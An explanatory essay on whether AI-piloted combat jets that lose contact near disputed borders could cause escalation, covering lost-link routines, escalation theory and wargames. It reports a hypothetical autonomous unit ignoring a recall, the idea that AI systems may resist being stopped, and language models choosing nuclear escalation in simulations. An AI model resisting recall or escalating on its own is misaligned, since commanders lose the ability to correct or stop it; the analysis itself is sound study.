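# AI-piloted combat aircraft out of contact near contested borders: escalation risks, doctrine and rules of engagement

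## AI-piloted combat aircraft, loss of contact and accidental escalation

An AI-piloted combat aircraft is an uncrewed military aircraft that can carry weapons and is flown by software that chooses at least some of its manoeuvres. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), that fly with crewed fighters and take tasks from them. In *Cockpit or Command Center*, the Washington think tank CSIS put the planned force at more than 1,000 aircraft and described related projects in China, Russia, Australia, India and other countries.

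Any uncrewed aircraft can lose its link to its operator, so that the two can no longer exchange commands and data. A lost link is a safety problem even over a country's own test range, but near a disputed border it is also a political one, because officers on the other side see an armed jet approaching and may be unable to find out whether anyone sent it. Whether such a jet could start or widen an unintended conflict by flying on alone or straying across the border depends partly on engineering and partly on how the other state interprets what it sees.

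### Remote control, automation and AI piloting

A crew in a ground station remotely pilots the MQ-9A Reaper, an armed American drone, and watches its sensors. An automated aircraft follows instructions that people wrote before take-off, such as a list of waypoints with a height and speed for each. In an AI-piloted aircraft, software uses sensor data to choose manoeuvres that nobody listed beforehand. An aircraft can switch between these modes in a single flight. A Reaper, for example, is remotely piloted while its link holds and automated once the link breaks. Most known cases of stray drones involve aircraft of this kind, which affects how useful the historical record is as a guide.

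Uncrewed combat jets can have two layers of software, flight control and mission autonomy. Suppose two such jets take off behind a crewed fighter to patrol a strip of sea 50 km short of a disputed boundary. Flight control software moves each jet's control surfaces, holds its height and speed, and steers it between waypoints, as airliner autopilots have done for decades. Mission autonomy begins when the fighter pilot assigns a task instead of a route, such as finding an unidentified aircraft and keeping it in view. The software then works out how to do the task, including which way to turn and how close to go. A jet can have excellent flight control and almost no mission autonomy, so the claim that an aircraft "flew itself" is ambiguous unless it is clear which layer was in use.

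An "AI-piloted" aircraft may manoeuvre skilfully under AI control but still depend on humans for the rest of the flight. In 2024, a US Air Force press release said that nobody touched the controls of the X-62A, a modified F-16 used to test AI pilots, during a flight that carried the Secretary of the Air Force. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI ran only in set portions of the test flights. It could not take off, travel to the practice area, return or land on its own, and it could dogfight only because the opposing aircraft sent it a continuous feed of high-quality data. The Air Force corrected the release after Browne and his co-authors enquired. They describe themselves as test pilots and oppose a rapid shift to autonomous fighters, and their account concerns one research aircraft.

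Manufacturers expect software to do more of the work. Mobility Engineering's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*, an article presenting the view of the Reaper's maker, General Atomics, describes aircraft that take off at the press of a button, search their own area of sea or sky, and contact humans only when they detect something on a prearranged list. In this scheme, a human still authorises every shot.

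Authority over an aircraft's weapons is separate from authority over its movement. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. A jet whose missiles stay locked until a human releases them meets the semi-autonomous definition, but it can still fly itself across a border.

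### How operators keep contact, and how they lose it

The simplest link is a direct radio beam between the aircraft and an antenna on the ground, a ship or another aircraft. At the frequencies that carry video and commands, radio travels in a nearly straight line, so the curve of the Earth sets the range. A standard approximation gives the distance in kilometres as

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A jet at 10,000 m can reach a 20 m mast from about 430 km away. If it drops to 300 m, the range shrinks to about 90 km, and a ridge in between can cut it further.

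Satellite links let operators control aircraft beyond the horizon, but they add delay. A signal relayed through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, takes about a quarter of a second to travel from operator to aircraft, and the image of the result takes as long to come back. A crew can tolerate this half-second delay on patrol, but it is a serious handicap in a close fight between jets, which is one reason to automate manoeuvring decisions on board the aircraft.

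US planners have lately favoured relaying control of CCA through a crewed fighter. Browne and colleagues recount that in early 2023 Air Force leaders wanted aircraft that could operate "untethered" where an enemy contested the radio spectrum. By late 2024 they wanted tight control over a line-of-sight link from a nearby pilot. This keeps a human close to the action, but an enemy can cut off every jet a fighter is directing by destroying that fighter or disabling its radio. Engineers hope to reduce this risk with mesh networks, in which each aircraft passes on the others' messages. Mobility Engineering describes a column of aircraft in which the rearmost stays outside the jammed area, keeps its satellite link and feeds data forward.

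It is still undecided whether the human controlling an AI-piloted jet should be a pilot flying nearby or someone at a command centre. A pilot can react faster to a changing fight, while a command centre has the wider picture, and CSIS would base the choice on the type of mission. If a pilot is in control, the jet may still be in contact with that pilot after both have lost contact with headquarters, and the pilot may then not learn that the neighbouring country has just put its air defences on alert.

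Terrain is the most common cause of a broken link. Equipment faults can also break it, and investigators do not always find them. An American MQ-1B Predator disappeared in September 2017 after its satellite link failed. The Air Force's inquiry attributed the failure to restore the link to "unknown reasons", according to Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019).

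Hostile forces can also interfere with an aircraft's radio signals by jamming, which drowns out a signal with noise, or spoofing, which replaces it with a false one. Jamming alone does not necessarily bring an aircraft down. According to the manufacturer, a Reaper with a jammed satellite link would keep flying, but its crew would see nothing until the aircraft left the affected area.

Operators may also break contact on purpose. Radio transmissions give away an aircraft's position, so an aircraft that must stay hidden transmits only when necessary, in short bursts. If a jet is supposed to be silent for ten minutes, its operators cannot tell during that time whether it is following its orders or has stopped receiving them.

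### What the aircraft does next

Because contact can fail at any moment, planners load a lost-link routine before take-off. The U.S. Air Force procedure for the RQ-7B Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, requires crews to enter the routine in the mission plan before launch. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, the Federal Aviation Administration tells US civil air traffic controllers that such a routine should include at least a route, points at which to circle, altitudes, a communications procedure, and places to end the flight if recovery is not feasible. The published examples are for older or smaller aircraft, and a CCA's settings could differ from all of them.

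According to the customer manual from Skydio, a maker of small drones, an aircraft that loses contact tries to reconnect and begins a countdown whose length the operator has set. If it is performing an automated task, it continues until the countdown ends. A small drone under manual control stops and hovers, but a jet can't hover, so it needs somewhere to fly.

The length of the countdown between losing contact and turning back matters a great deal near a border. Fern and colleagues used procedures then in service in a NASA simulation of how air traffic controllers cope with lost links. Under one of them, the aircraft turned for home one minute after the link failed. At 900 km/h, a jet covers 15 km in that minute. On the imagined sortie, a jet heading straight for the boundary from 50 km away would turn back 35 km short of it. If the planners had set five minutes instead, because they expected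 long spells of radio silence, the jet would be 25 km past the boundary before it began to turn.

When the timer runs out, the aircraft may climb or hold. Climbing extends its radio horizon. By the formula above, going from 300 m to 3,000 m increases the range to a 20 m mast from about 90 km to about 240 km. The same geometry applies to radar, so a jet that climbs to regain contact also becomes visible to radars across the border when nobody can explain its actions.

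The aircraft then flies to a set point and circles there in case the link returns. If the link does not return, the aircraft follows its stored route home and lands automatically, or it ends the flight. The Shadow's procedure uses the same location for waiting and ditching. Some aircraft also carry a flight termination system, which deliberately ends the flight when safe recovery is impossible.

*System Considerations*, part of a US Navy training text, requires every uncrewed aircraft to have an automatic means of recovery so that people know what it will do when it loses its link. But only people who know the routine can predict what the aircraft will do. *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a George Mason University paper, notes that manufacturers and operators use different procedures, which makes the aircraft harder for controllers to anticipate. An FAA technical report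 adds that the paper authorisations for these flights do not get lost-link information to controllers effectively. While those controllers work for the same country as the drone, a radar officer on the other side of a disputed line has no copy of the plan at all. To that officer, a jet circling at a holding point looks much like one waiting for orders.

### Three ways to go where nobody sent it

Unsanctioned movement means flight to a place or along a path that no responsible human approved. It can happen even when the aircraft is unarmed and every component works.

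An aircraft that has lost contact may be following an outdated plan. For example, planners might approve its return route at dawn, and the two governments might agree at noon to keep aircraft out of the area the route crosses. An operator with a working link would send a new route, but an aircraft out of contact will fly the old one. Better flight software will not solve this problem, because the aircraft has not received word of the agreement.

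The aircraft's navigation may give a false position. Most aircraft combine satellite navigation with inertial sensors, which work out position from the aircraft's own accelerations. If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the inertial estimate drifts, typically by about a nautical mile per hour of flight. If an enemy spoofs the signal, the error can be larger, and the enemy can choose its direction. A geofence, a boundary stored in the software that the aircraft is built not to cross, offers little protection against these errors because the software checks the boundary against the same false position.

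The software may also pick a path that its task permits but its commander did not intend. In the earlier example of a jet told to keep an unidentified aircraft in view, suppose the aircraft turns and flies along the edge of a buffer zone, and the best viewing angle is inside the zone. If nobody entered the zone as a limit, the software breaks no rule by going in. A human wingman would probably stay out, because pilots know much about their commander's wishes that orders don't state. CSIS wants CCA to show initiative as an extension of the commander's intent, within the limits of the mission, which presupposes that someone can write that intent down in full. Browne and colleagues doubt that software will cope well when conditions differ from its training data, and point to research in which AI systems under attack reported high confidence in wrong answers.

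Every uncrewed aircraft is vulnerable to outdated plans and false positions, so the record of older drones is directly relevant to these problems. That record is much less useful for studying unintended choices, because a Reaper that has lost its link makes no choices of that kind. How often an AI-piloted aircraft makes them out of contact depends on whether it is designed to keep mission autonomy on after the link drops or to switch to a fixed routine. If it switches, it flies as an ordinary automated aircraft within minutes.

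### Which line did it cross?

A border is contested when states dispute where it runs, who controls it or the status of the area around it. India and China, for example, have no agreed map of the Line of Actual Control that separates their forces in the Himalayas. The dispute includes the airspace above, so an aircraft can be in its own country's airspace on one side's map and intruding on the other's.

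Sovereign airspace lies above a state's land and its territorial sea, which extends at most 12 nautical miles (about 22 km) from the coast. Entering it without permission is the most serious way a foreign military aircraft can stray. A buffer zone is a strip that the parties, or an outside body such as the United Nations, keep clear of some or all forces. The best-known example is the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, which is about four kilometres wide. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h crosses it in about 16 seconds. Entering a buffer zone breaks an arrangement between enemies, and may do so even where ownership of the ground below is not at issue.

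An air defence identification zone is an area in which a state asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves, so that its air force has time to assess them before they get close. Such zones usually extend far into international airspace, and declaring one does not make that airspace sovereign. Foreign military aircraft often fly through these zones, and fighters go up to meet them. Trouble arises where a zone covers disputed territory, as in the East China Sea, where the zone that China declared in 2013 overlaps Japan's and includes islands that both countries claim.

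The law and a state's rules of engagement determine what it may do about an intruder in each kind of airspace. Rules of engagement are the orders that specify when, where and against whom its military may use force. The immediate difficulty for the aircraft is that its geofence has to follow somebody's map. If the neighbouring state draws the border differently, a jet can compute its position correctly and stay within its geofence but still, in the neighbour's view, have invaded.

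### From a stray aircraft to a wider conflict

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Under this definition, escalation depends partly on perception. Thresholds are often vague, and according to the study, governments sometimes do not know their own until an event forces them to decide.

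In deliberate escalation, a state crosses a threshold more or less knowingly, either to gain an advantage or to signal that worse may follow. A commander who sends an uncrewed jet across a contested border as a warning is escalating deliberately, even if the jet is uncrewed to keep the warning mild.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee how the act will affect the other side. The political scientist Barry Posen, who did much to shape the term, argued in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992) that ordinary land, sea or air operations could lead to nuclear war without an accident and without anyone preferring it. In his central case, a conventional war in Europe, NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines for sound military reasons, and Moscow might conclude that it was losing its ability to survive a nuclear first strike. RAND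 extends the idea beyond nuclear weapons, citing the Korean War. In 1950 American leaders considered and dismissed the risk that China would intervene as UN forces drove north. Historians long placed Beijing's threshold for intervening near the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, but later work with Chinese records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, much further south. A patrol of uncrewed jets could cause escalation in the same way if its commander considers it routine surveillance and the neighbouring state takes it for the start of an attack on its radars.

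Accidental escalation begins with an event that no leader ordered. RAND's examples include bombing the wrong target and straying across a geographical boundary. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force responded the next night with its first raid on Berlin, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. An uncrewed jet that crosses a border because of an outdated plan or false position data also fits this category.

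A jet whose software chose a permitted but unintended path is harder to classify, because the software did select the move. RAND's category of accidental escalation can still cover it, since it includes cases in which forces act deliberately but against their leaders' intent, either because orders were unclear or because leaders did not know the standing procedures. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US units created several such risks of escalation by following standard procedures unfamiliar to national leaders. The RAND team had in mind human subordinates, who can be trained, and can be questioned and disciplined afterwards. Software that does exactly what its task allows is more like a procedure leaders did not know about than an officer who disobeys orders.

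Distinguishing deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation is useful because the remedies differ. Threats may deter a deliberate act but cannot prevent a malfunction. For inadvertent escalation, RAND recommends that each side clarify its thresholds. For accidents, it recommends reliable equipment, training, suitable rules of engagement and firm command and control, but warns that none of these removes the risk. Some remedies also conflict, since a force that is ready to deter an attack may be more prone to accidents. The neighbour's air-defence commander, who has only a radar track and a few minutes to decide, cannot tell the cases apart, because a warning, a misjudged patrol and a navigation failure can all produce the same track. If that commander fires in response to an accident, the escalation then includes a deliberate act.

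The danger of that choice depends on crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other is about to. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, traces it to the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw in 1960 that the fear of a surprise attack could itself push a state to attack. Acton applies the term only to the first use of nuclear weapons. Hermann, writing on Soviet-American relations, defined it more broadly, as mutual confidence that both sides have very strong reasons not to start a major military attack even under grave provocation. The broader definition suits border crises because most of them begin with conventional forces.

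*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares the cost of striking first with the potential cost of waiting and risking the enemy's strike. A simplified version shows how a stray aircraft can affect that choice. Let S be the cost of striking first, W the cost of being struck, and p the chance that the enemy is about to strike, and suppose that waiting costs nothing if no strike comes. Waiting is then the better course as long as p × W is smaller than S. If S is 40 and W is 100, a government should wait unless it puts the chance of attack above 40 per cent. A jet over the border barely changes either cost, but it raises p, most strongly when p is already high because troops have moved or talks have collapsed. Real governments do not calculate this neatly, and Acton notes that such models leave out emotion, bad advice and poor communication, among other things.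 He also stresses that Schelling saw the fear of surprise attack as a danger for states whose relations were already badly strained, not as the only cause of war or even necessarily the main one.

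## The view that aircraft out of contact make border crises more dangerous

People who hold this view argue that a government trying to avoid war in a crisis has to restrain its forces, explain what they have done and change course as the other side responds. An armed aircraft that nobody can reach, they say, makes all three harder. Most of the writing behind this view concerns autonomous weapons, which select and engage their own targets, so its arguments need to be reassessed for a jet that flies itself but leaves the decision to fire to people.

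Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has set out the danger most fully. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) lists unintended escalation among the possible results of a failure, alongside civilian deaths and friendly fire. In *Army of None* (2018), a Carnegie Council talk about his book of the same name, he asked what happens when a Predator drone has as much autonomy as a self-driving car. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued in the journal *Survival* in 2017 that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable. Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) traces the danger to faster operations and weaker human control, and adds that rivals cannot see how each other's systems are programmed. Some supporters of the technology share the worry. A US government commission on AI, quoted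 by the Arms Control Association, expected benefits from well-tested autonomous weapons but warned that their unchecked use around the world could cause unintended escalation.

### Leaders cannot call it back

For Scharre, controlling an autonomous system means being able to predict what it will do, including where it will fail, and to correct it when that prediction is wrong. He uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a system could do before someone corrects it, which depends on how hazardous the task is and how much time passes between the failure and the correction.

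A lost link delays correction. The pilot supervising an AI-piloted jet can no longer order it to turn around, even though nobody has changed its software or unlocked its weapons. The jet's course is then corrected when its lost-link routine begins. If planners told the jet to carry on with its task, that happens only when the task ends or the fuel runs low, and a jet with an hour's fuel left can fly about 900 km.

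Human approval works well as a safeguard on weapons because a missile can safely stay unfired until approval comes. But a jet has to keep flying while it waits for approval, and if it is near a border, officers on the other side will try to read a purpose into whatever course it takes.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which commanders recall an autonomous unit as a crisis eases, but the unit carries on because the recall conflicts with its instruction to defend at all costs. The paper cites no weapon that has behaved this way. But a unit whose software obeys every order it receives would also carry on if a broken link kept the recall from reaching it, so the recall problem doesn't depend on the paper's more speculative claim that AI systems may resist being stopped.

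The argument is weak for a jet that turns for home within a minute of losing contact, since its leaders would probably have ordered that anyway. It is much stronger for a jet designed to keep going. Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) notes that US planners value autonomous systems partly because they could keep operating when an enemy jams their communications. But a president could not call them off while they were jammed.

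### It cannot learn that the politics have changed

Governments in a crisis communicate partly through what their forces do. Laird describes a state that scales back its operations to show restraint or make room for talks. Software programmed to exploit every tactical opening might treat the lull as a chance to press forward. It might also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack.

A human pilot out of radio contact also flies on old orders, so this view holds only if software would do worse. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 pilot named Charles Maultsby got lost near the North Pole because the northern lights hid the stars he was navigating by. He flew into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept him. According to Michael Dobbs's *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), Maultsby worked out where he was partly because he picked up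 Russian music on his radio. Crewed aircraft can therefore also stray during a crisis, but Maultsby found his way out using a clue that no planner had put in his instructions.

Designers could give an AI pilot a radio receiver and train it to notice such clues. That might help it find its way home, but it would still be following outdated orders.

### When two automated forces meet

Altmann and Sauer were especially worried about two swarms of autonomous weapons facing each other at short range. Each side's software would react to the other's, and because the two sides are enemies, nobody could have tested the programs together. A false alarm, such as a glint of sunlight that a sensor mistakes for a rocket flame, could start an exchange of fire before any human understood what was happening. CNAS (2021) describes combat too fast for humans to control, which Chinese scholars call a battlefield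 "singularity" and some Americans call "hyperwar". CNAS warns that people could lose control of escalation in such a war and have great difficulty ending it.

Writers on the subject often compare this danger with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Defense One (2015) describes an automated sale that interacted with high-frequency trading programs and wiped nearly 10 per cent off the Dow Jones index in minutes. According to the official US inquiry, a fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, with no limit on price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster and the price fell further. A five-second automatic pause on the futures exchange broke the cycle, and prices began to recover.

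The comparison partly holds for aircraft. Like trading firms, rival air forces write their software in secret, and each jet's program reacts to the other jet's moves. Together, the two programs can produce a result that neither air force wanted, even though both work as designed.

The comparison with trading programs is weaker on speed. A trading program can place an order in less than a thousandth of a second, but a jet flying at 900 km/h takes about 28 seconds to reverse direction in a turn at three times the force of gravity. Two jets reacting to each other's movements would need tens of seconds or even minutes to create a serious danger. An alert officer with a working link could intervene in that time, although a head of government probably could not. The term "machine speed" suits conflict involving cyberattacks, jamming and automatic missile defence much better than conflict between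 patrolling aircraft.

When the aircraft is out of contact, though, nobody can step in, even if events move slowly. A much slower episode shows what can happen when nobody does. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at 0.998 times the first seller's, so each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent. The programs updated only about once a day, but nobody was checking them, and the higher price passed $23 million.

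Battlefields lack the circuit breakers that regulators have installed in markets to suspend trading in a stock if its price moves too fast, as CNAS (2018) points out. Nor can anyone undo a collision or a shoot-down the way exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 crash. The ordinary rules for encounters at sea and in the air also fit uncrewed vehicles badly, according to a CNAS report covered by Breaking Defense.

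### One fault in every aircraft

The jets in an AI-piloted fleet run the same software, so an error in one is probably present in all of them, whereas a human pilot who misreads a map takes only one aircraft off course. Scharre's worst case is many autonomous weapons failing at once.

Suppose 20 jets are patrolling near a border, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of straying on any patrol. If their failures are independent, the chance that three or more stray on the same patrol is about one in a million. If they instead share a software fault that conditions trigger on one patrol in a thousand, all 20 stray together on that patrol. The average number of strays is the same in both cases, but a neighbouring country might accept that one jet had got lost and would find it much harder to believe that 20 had.

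Aircraft have already suffered a shared fault of this kind. In February 2007, a software error disabled much of the navigation and communications on a group of F-22 fighters as they crossed the 180th meridian during the model's first overseas deployment. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. The error had stayed hidden until the jets reached the meridian, and a mistake in a stored border could stay hidden in the same way.

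In slides published by NSI (2018), Scharre asks whether a system "fails safe" or "fails deadly". For a jet that only moves, much depends on where the fault sends it. The air force would be embarrassed if 20 jets abandoned a patrol and went home, but if their stored border were 10 km out of place, the result could look like an invasion. Air forces can reduce the danger by updating a few aircraft at a time or by checking positions with separately written software, though both take time and money.

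### What supervision achieved in 2003

Human supervision doesn't always prevent a disaster, though these arguments all suggest that things would go better if a person could step in. In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. CNAS (2017) treats both incidents as a warning about highly automated weapons. Patriot began as a defence against aircraft and only later gained the ability to intercept missiles, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

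The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified the returning aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile. The Tornado's identification signal was not working. The Patriot crew's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that could have exposed the mistake. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board. The F-18 was lost about ten days later. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes how a false missile track led a commander to order the launchers to a ready state. Because the system was set to fire automatically, it then fired.

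The Tornado case shows how little a human decision may add when the crew has one minute and the computer has already supplied an answer. The F-18 case shows that people can set off an automatic action without intending to. Defense One stresses that these operators had physical access to their equipment, which nobody has to an aircraft hundreds of kilometres away.

Both shootings, however, involved a ground battery firing at crewed aircraft, so they offer little evidence about how an AI-piloted jet would behave and more about what might happen to one. An air defence crew across a disputed border could likewise have a minute to judge an aircraft that doesn't answer, relying on a computer's label and in poor contact with headquarters. Because Britain and the United States were allies, the shootings don't show how a hostile government would respond to a mistaken shot.

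### RAND's wargame

Evidence on how rival governments would respond is scarce. Leys writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that scholars have largely neglected the question, and he constructs five crisis scenarios to explore it. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame to study it, which they reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020).

In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong explains that the team ran a wargame to find out whether decisions at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

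The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, published a move-by-move account. The United States opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modernised. The United States and Japan then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China next followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The blockade baffled the American side and failed.

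China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a missile attack on the allied fleets and declared victory after they withdrew.

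RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Wong said the machines escalated in ways the humans didn't expect and couldn't manage, and that the first deaths made it "a different game".

The sequence of moves supports the finding about misunderstanding more than the one about speed. The Americans could not make sense of the one-ship blockade, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. Governments seem to have had time to consider the steps that widened the war most, which were sinking a crewed submarine and firing on the fleets. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. The same scenario might also have ended differently with different players. No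 jet strayed across a border in the game, and the one severed connection, between the carrier and its AI, changed little.

RAND also compared forces by whether humans or machines made the decisions and which were physically present. It judged escalation least likely when humans decided and machines were present, and most likely when machines decided and humans were present. An AI-piloted jet with a working link belongs in the safer group. If it loses the link and its mission autonomy stays on, the machine makes the decisions, and the danger depends partly on whether the aircraft it meets has a crew.

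More recent games use AI models as players. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which five language models acted as national decision-makers. All five showed some initial escalation. Peaceful moves were more common than aggressive ones, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Xu and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results with 12 newer models and found that better reasoning did not remove the risk. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, placed AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and argue that the source of such escalation is still unknown. These experiments are more relevant to a headquarters that asks an AI model how to respond to a stray aircraft than to software that flies a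 jet, because that software does not choose among diplomatic and nuclear options.

### Why a state might accept the risk

Schelling saw that a state might gain from lost control, which the arguments so far treat as something every government would want to avoid. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he discussed the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government can credibly threaten to create some risk of a war that would ruin both sides, even though it can't credibly threaten to start one. Schelling compared this to two people in a rowing boat, one of whom wants the other to row. The other won't believe a threat to tip the boat over and drown them both, but has a reason to row if the first person starts rocking it.

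As a simplified example, suppose a disputed island is worth 10 to one state and 5 to its rival, and each would lose 100 in a war. The first state would accept a risk of war of up to 10 per cent to keep the island, and the rival only up to 5 per cent. If the first state creates a 7 per cent risk, the rival should back down. The first state must not fully control the risk, because otherwise the rival would expect it to stop before war broke out.

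Jets that keep patrolling after they lose contact could serve this purpose. A government might announce that it cannot recall them if anyone jams them, so the neighbour must either leave them alone or accept the danger. RAND's players did something similar when they changed the autonomy settings on their systems to show resolve. A government that wants to show resolve in this way has a reason to keep a dangerous setting that engineers could fix.

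This bargaining method has serious weaknesses. The neighbour can't see an autonomy setting and may assume that the government is bluffing. Such a signal can fail, as it did when China did not respond to the autonomous missile defences in RAND's game. The threat must also end when the neighbour gives way, but a jet that nobody can reach may carry on. If both states use this method and each creates an independent 7 per cent risk, the total is about 13.5 per cent, more than either was willing to accept. A jet that strays by accident creates the danger without any bargaining advantage, because its government has made no demand that the neighbour could meet.

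### If the aircraft can only move

The main reply to this view is that most of its worst outcomes require a weapon that fires without human approval. Scharre's extreme case is a weapon that keeps engaging the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Altmann and Sauer's accidental battle needs both swarms to be free to shoot, and Laird also writes about autonomous weapons. If a jet's missiles stay locked until a person releases them, losing the link also disarms it. It can't start a "flash war" or attack after mistaking a lull for an opportunity.

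This reply does little to address the problems of recall and outdated orders, since neither depends on firing a weapon. A shared software fault can still send many jets the wrong way together. The danger from interacting systems is then limited to chases, close passes and collisions, but those can be serious. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and China detained the American crew for 11 days. That crisis ended without fighting, after diplomats had time to work on it.

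Laird's argument about the pressure to strike first also holds in part, because it depends on what the other side fears the jets could do. In the earlier example, a government had reason to strike first once it put the chance of attack above 40 per cent. If it believes that a fleet of AI-piloted jets could destroy its air defences within minutes, it may raise its estimate of the harm from being struck from 100 to 160, which lowers the threshold to 25 per cent. Laird thinks Russia would be especially sensitive to this, because some of the radars and command posts that protect its conventional forces also serve its nuclear forces.

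When a jet out of contact can fly but not fire, a wider conflict requires someone on the other side to decide to shoot, and then further decisions by both governments. Each decision gives people a chance to stop. But the person deciding whether to shoot will see an armed aircraft on radar and cannot check that its missiles are disabled.

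## The view that uncrewed aircraft make crises easier to contain

People who hold the opposite view expect many incidents that would have led to fighting over a crewed aircraft to end in diplomacy when the aircraft is uncrewed. A state that shoots down an uncrewed jet has killed no one and has no captured pilot to show on television. The government that owned the jet can buy another, lodge a protest, or say that the aircraft malfunctioned and take no further action. This argument depends on no one being aboard, so it applies to an AI-piloted jet as much as to a remotely piloted one.

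Most of the evidence comes from Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and former US Air Force officer. In *Wargame of Drones* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2022), he calls this view "remote-controlled restraint". He begins with two incidents from 2015. Russia publicly ignored it when Turkey destroyed a drone, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed jet.

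### Why a lost machine might provoke less

According to Lin-Greenberg, governments retaliate partly to prevent further attacks and partly out of anger. A government trying to prevent further attacks tries to match its response to the harm it suffered, because a larger response may provoke a larger reply. If it has lost only a drone, it may see no need to destroy the missile battery responsible. Anger makes people want to punish, and experiments have found that it also makes them more willing to take risks, but people have less reason to be angry about the loss of a drone than about the death of a crew.

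A government that loses a drone can also decline to acknowledge it. Lin-Greenberg's doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), recounts that the United States generally refused to acknowledge the drones it lost during the Cold War, even when its rivals paraded the wreckage through their capitals. Denial is much harder when a pilot survives. In May 1960 the United States claimed that a U-2 missing near the Soviet border was a weather research plane that had strayed. Nikita Khrushchev then announced that the Soviet Union had captured the pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit in Paris collapsed later that month.

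### The shootdown wargame

In November 2017 Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams of three to five. Half of the participants had worked in air defence or drone operations. Each team acted as planners at a US regional air operations centre and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

In the scenario, the invented country of Katunia was in a territorial dispute with Dakastan, an invented American ally. Katunia had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage had fallen on Katunian soil. Four teams, chosen at random, learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a small crewed plane, and that all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise identical, and nobody played Katunia.

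All three teams that lost the crewed plane recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost the drone did. The strikes were fairly cautious. One team chose a single missile site and planned to hit it from friendly airspace, and another chose aircraft hangars to limit casualties. But two of the three teams would also have sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

The teams that lost a drone all responded, because they worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks. One moved later flights away from the border and wanted diplomats to condemn Katunia. Another threatened sanctions and planned to escort future drones with fighters. A third raised the alert level of US forces and sent another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth staged a show of force near the disputed area. According to the dissertation, one of these teams had at first agreed to destroy the missile site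 and then changed its mind. The planned fighter escorts fit the theory poorly, because they would expose pilots to any further missile attack.

There were only seven games, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim that they support statistical inference. Still, the split would rarely arise by chance. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whether or not the plane they lost had a crew, random assignment would give the crewed plane to exactly those three only once in 35 times.

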